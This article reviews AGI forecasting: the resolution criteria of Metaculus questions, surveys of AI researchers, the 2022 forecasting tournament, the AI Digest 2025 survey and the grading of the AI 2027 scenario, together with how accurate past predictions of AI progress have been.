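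Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with meeting this clause. It beat real people in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, but the judges were students and online workers. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objected that fooling many people doesn't mean fooling a trained judge. Because Loebner judges had asked the chatbots common-sense puzzles, Metaculus' administrators similarly concluded that the clause means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, a standard that GPT-4.5's win doesn't meet.

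The organisers discontinued the Loebner contest after holding it without judges in 2019. Metaculus administrators resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as "Ambiguous" because it depended on a medal that nobody was going to award. The weakly general question stayed open because its wording requires only a test of the same type, but the administrators now have to decide what the defunct contest would have accepted.

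The forecasts suggest that people are unsure how the question will be resolved. In October 2026, the community collectively put a 25% probability on a date before 23 September 2026, even though the question was still open. Some of those forecasts may be out of date, and others may come from people who expect the administrators to rule eventually that an existing system had already qualified.

### The "first general AI system" question

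The harder question also has four clauses, which at least some humans must be able to complete.

| Clause | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No known test in this format |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people | No known demonstration |
| Average at least 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice test | Probably within reach of the best models |
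| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS with one attempt each | Unclear for lack of recent scores |

The judges in the Turing test have to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. Although the clause requires a system to pass "reliably", one well-designed demonstration is enough. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted only 15 minutes, and the Finnish games lasted at most 100 minutes.

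The MMLU clause has changed. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, keeps the earlier wording, which required a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject. A March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the 90% average, so a model can make up for one very weak subject with high scores in the others. People who answered under the old wording were therefore forecasting a slightly harder event.

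Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, compared existing systems with these clauses and found that GPT-4o fell just short on MMLU, at 88.7%. On APPS, the best figure available was 22%, from GPT-4. Developers hadn't tested most of the best models on either benchmark, so Ånestrand guessed from another programming benchmark that OpenAI's newer o3 would score over 50% on APPS. A high APPS score would also be somewhat unreliable, since Barnett found that wrong programs could pass its tests.

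The same system has to meet all four clauses, so a language model that answers the exams and a separate robot that builds the Ferrari would not count. The system must be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a question or name the car's parts as it assembles them.

### When nobody runs the test

A question with several conditions resolves only when somebody shows that one system meets all of them, which can take longer than building the system. Developers gain little from publishing scores on MMLU or APPS once their customers care about harder benchmarks, and they have no obvious commercial reason to have a robot assemble a model Ferrari. Metaculus' separate question, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), was still open in November 2025, although models had been scoring in the high eighties on MMLU for well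 over a year.

Suppose a system able to meet every clause appears at the start of 2028, and each year there is a 30% chance that somebody runs the missing tests. The chance that the question is still open two years later is 0.7², or 49%. A forecaster who correctly predicted when the system would appear should therefore give a median resolution date around the start of 2030. Anyone who reads that median as the date of the technology will place it about two years too late.

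The question can resolve without a test. Manifold's copy resolves on the first of three events: a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. Accepting the developers' statement makes the question much easier to settle but relies on people with a stake in the answer. Greg Brockman's remark about the AGI era wouldn't qualify, because he didn't say that Astra met these criteria.

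Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) has a single condition, a Turing test, so it doesn't rely on old benchmarks. The conversation must last at least two hours. The judges and human competitors must all be experts on current AI and how it fails, and must all try to make the machine lose. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human competitors.

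The pass mark is more lenient than it sounds, because with five human competitors the machine only has to seem more human than one of them. A machine indistinguishable from people would do so with a given judge five times in six, and with ten independent judges it would pass more than 99% of the time. Under Kapor and Kurzweil's rules, the same machine would have at best a 56% chance in a single trial. The test is hard almost entirely because its judges would know to try jailbreaks and bizarre messages, which few of Jones and Bergen's judges did.

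In October 2025, the median forecast for this question, from 175 forecasters, was 10 May 2029. The question also depends on somebody organising the test, and expert panels are harder to recruit than students. Kapor and Kurzweil's bet should produce at least one two-hour test by the end of 2029, but its rules don't require the judges to know anything about AI.

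## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

People still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, so nobody can score forecasts of its arrival to everyone's satisfaction. Researchers have instead checked old predictions whose dates have passed and short-term forecasts of measures such as benchmark scores and company revenue. Some groups of forecasters expected too much progress and others too little.

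### Public predictions since 1950

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the stated year if it was given a 50% chance. Predictions were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong no matter when human-level AI arrives.

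Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about predictions of when AI will arrive. The joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from their own deaths seems unfair, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The other joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, has some support, because 34% of the predictions classed as expert and 39% of the others put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's.

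That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Katja Grace pointed out that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person made the prediction. Its label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

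Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by profession. Human-level AI was 10 to 25 years away in 54% of predictions by researchers working on AGI, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of the rest. The data are sparse, but AI Impacts (2015) also found that, among predictions made since 2000, the median date predicted by AI researchers was 18 years later than the median for AGI researchers.

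AGI researchers may know something other forecasters don't, but their field also attracts optimists. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates, by rough judgement rather than measurement, that this kind of selection can make a group's median forecast about two decades too early, and that using public statements instead of surveys adds less than another decade.

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that these looked much like all the others, and inferred that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors. However, a prediction could have failed by then only if its predicted date had passed. A 1970 forecast of AI within twenty years had failed, but one of AI within sixty years was still open. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that failed predictions should therefore tend to have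 shorter time horizons than the full set. If they don't, the older predictions must have differed from the newer ones, which weakens the inference from older predictions to recent ones.

The early predictions also don't represent what most researchers believed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data, has only six predictions from before 1980, and these probably put human-level AI sooner than later predictions did. In 1972, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) reports knowing of no other survey about human-level AI for the next three decades. Most of Michie's respondents seem to have thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala counted the whole survey as a single prediction in their database.

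### Surveys of AI researchers

Modern surveys avoid some of this selection by inviting everyone who has recently published at leading AI conferences, though not everyone answers. AI Impacts has run several since 2016. Its main question is when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the survey published in 2026.

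The wording of the question matters more than any of these changes. In the 2023 survey, some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their median was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Respondents may have read "occupation" as a whole job, including its responsibilities and personal contact, and "task" as something easier.

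People also give earlier dates when asked for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening than when given a year and asked for the probability. AI Impacts kept its main wording much the same between surveys, so the shift from 2060 to 2047 probably reflects a real change of opinion, but neither date deserves much confidence.

The surveys also asked about nearer milestones, and researchers erred in both directions. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2026, and language models could probably do so by 2023. Respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, only around 2050. This is very likely within reach already, given the perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. But they also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about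 2022, which didn't happen.

In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027. In 2023, they moved that estimate to 2025, although models could arguably already do it. Nobody had set formal rules for deciding when the milestone was met, so the comparison is approximate. Still, researchers seem to have been slow to recognise what language models could do, even after the models were available to try.

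### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines the 38 questions, out of the tournament's 172, that had answers by mid-2025.

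The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, questions on 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
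| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. A single person who held the superforecasters' four probabilities and treated the results as independent would have put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But the same improvement in large language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. When events are closely linked, the chance that they all happen can be as high as the chance of the least likely one, here 2.3%.

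The Olympiad question asked when AI would first win gold. Like other questions about dates, it had an answer by 2025 only because the event came early. Looking only at questions that already have answers makes forecasters seem too cautious, because it leaves out the events that haven't happened yet.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than actually was.

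Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't a significant difference. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend.

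Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The simple methods had an advantage on this set of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But assuming no change would have predicted the four AI results very poorly.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

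In a later survey, the website AI Digest asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what happened. AI Digest found respondents mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so their views were far from typical of AI researchers.

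Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of those ranges should have contained it.

| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
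| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

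The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld and overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened, which raised the starting score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. From that score, respondents expected a gain of about 16 percentage points, and the actual gain was about 9.

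On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges contained the result. (Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% after writing its analysis, so the figure for that benchmark may be out of date.) This suggests excellent calibration, but it is limited evidence because the hundreds of ranges covered only five outcomes, and the same few models produced most of those outcomes. If progress had been a little faster that year, nearly all the forecasters would have looked too cautious.

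The revenue forecasts were much worse. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given about $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for these medians is

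$$\frac{(0.60-1)^2 + (0.65-1)^2 + (0.30-1)^2}{3} \approx 0.26$$

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents by, and OpenAI was rating its own models. The miss on weapons is still informative. Many respondents doubted that a model could help someone with only basic training to create such a threat, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2 probably could.

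Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the survey and reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after she submitted her forecast. She expected revenue of about $17 billion, only slightly more than the median respondent did.

### Grading AI 2027

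Some forecasters write a detailed story about the future instead of answering separate questions. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In this scenario, AI companies fully automate coding early in 2027 and have superintelligence by the end of that year.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing. It was never a shared best guess, since Lifland's own median for AGI in April 2025 was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. If events had followed the scenario's timeline, Lifland's forecast would have been several years too late.

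AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures AI progress as a fraction of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. If AI took twelve months to reach a level the scenario had it reach in six, the pace would be 50%. The paper estimates an overall pace of about 65% for 2025.

That figure depends on how the authors combined the results. They grouped 15 numerical predictions into categories and averaged the categories. The average of the individual predictions is 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer their lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less central to AI progress. Their reason is sensible, but they chose the method after they could see the results.

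The separate results varied widely:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's leading company.
- The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 104% of the pace in one of the authors' models, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

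The authors thought most of the scenario's descriptions, such as that of AI agents as capable but unreliable, were on track. One exception was the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which they had put at three to nine months and now estimated at two months at most.

The pace can be turned into a new date. The start of 2027 was 21 months after the scenario's publication, and at 65% of the pace those months would take

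$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months}$$

so the events of early 2027 would happen around the end of that year. The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same fraction of the predicted pace, which the authors themselves doubt. They expected the growth of computing power and staff to slow, and moved the date to mid-2028 to allow for this.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026. It estimates the pace at 70–90% and uses 75% for its calculations. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the update also dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. SWE-bench had been one of the clearest misses.

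In the new grading, the largest forecasting error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown as much as predicted, according to the poll the authors used. Their forecast of how much AI speeds up research at AI companies also scored badly. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of them attributed this mostly to their having lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The scenario was less accurate about mid-2026 than about the start of the year. For example, it said China would merge its AI projects into one, which apparently has not happened.

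The authors graded their own work and use the grades as evidence for their current forecasts. They published the predictions and results, so others can redo the grading with different weights.

Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a similar scenario in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the 2021 scenario's accuracy but lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so he had a stake in Kokotajlo's reputation.

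### Medians that move

Forecasters also revise their predictions before anyone can score them. At the end of 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for the "first general AI system" was 2031. The date moved later over the following months, even though AI systems kept improving, then moved earlier again, reaching November 2030 by October 2026.

A forecaster's median can move later without any error. Asha, the imaginary forecaster who spread her probability evenly over the ten years from the start of 2026, has a median of 2031. If AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2028, she should spread her probability evenly over the remaining eight years, which moves her median to 2032. She has learnt only that AI didn't arrive in the first two years, which she had thought 80% likely.

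Forecasts also change when forecasters correct their own reasoning. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, partly because he and his colleagues corrected errors in their model. Kokotajlo (2026) reports in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Lifland's median then moved earlier by about a year and a half, mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than the two men expected. Kokotajlo's own median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 at the same time.

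Over about a year, Lifland's median moved four years later and then more than a year earlier. Readers should expect any single forecast, even a careful forecaster's, to change by a similar amount before long.

Metaculus reported in 2023 that its forecasts on settled AI questions had been better than chance. But its median date for Chollet's benchmark of abstract puzzles was a year and a half too late. This is only weak evidence that its current median for AGI is also too late, because it comes from a single benchmark.

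### Underestimated benchmarks, overestimated effects?

The results of past forecasts don't fit well with the common summary that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's effects in the world.

| Forecasters | Benchmarks and similar tests | Effects in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Too low | – |
| AI Digest respondents | About right or too low, except SWE-bench | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
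| Cotra | Mostly too high | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench too high | Revenue slightly low, valuation and public attention too high |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Diplomacy too late | Propaganda too high |

The first half of the summary fits the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 better than the later ones. Forecasters may have learnt from their mistakes. But the AI Digest respondents were a self-selected group who expected rapid progress, and they were predicting only one year ahead, while those in the 2022 tournament were predicting up to three. These explanations are hard to separate because no group of forecasters has answered comparable questions over several years.

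Question selection could also produce this pattern. People write questions about benchmarks that current systems find difficult, and AI developers then work on those benchmarks because they attract attention. A forecaster who treated such a benchmark as a random sample of difficult tasks would underestimate progress on it. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey instead overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, arguing, probably correctly, that developers would work hard to raise their scores on it.

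Forecasters overestimated public concern and propaganda but underestimated revenue, and these are very different things. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, so it is arguably the best single measure of usefulness among those the forecasters considered. But it comes from a few companies, and it can grow because they gain customers or raise prices, without any change in what AI can do.

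There is better support for a narrower claim, that forecasters expected the public to react to AI more than it did. But this support comes largely from one poll question, which asks people to name the country's most important problem. Someone can worry a great deal about AI and still name the cost of living.

### From benchmarks to AGI

So far, this record hardly helps in deciding whose AGI forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more accurate in the short run did not hold noticeably different views from the rest about the risks humanity faces this century. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 had slightly better scores on the benchmark questions than those who expected it by then (0.059 against −0.014), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

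Two people can agree about future benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree more about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards AGI than about how fast the scores will rise. A correct forecast of a score on RE-Bench supports neither side, because the benchmark's seven problems are much tidier than real AI research. A benchmark can help show which of two forecasters is right about AGI only when their disagreement depends on a trend that the benchmark measures.

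A forecast can also be right about most of its inputs and still give a poor date. In 2020, Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world from the computing power it might need. In a passage quoted under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander credits her with coming close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that improved algorithms would make computing about 30% more effective each year, and he puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, the two rates multiply the effect of the same computing power by

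$$1.3^5 \approx 3.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3^5 = 243$$

so this one error was large enough to outweigh what she got right. Cotra had said that this was the part of the estimate she was least sure of.

A few questions about AGI itself will have answers by the end of the decade, including one from the 2022 tournament on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (0.99/0.91).
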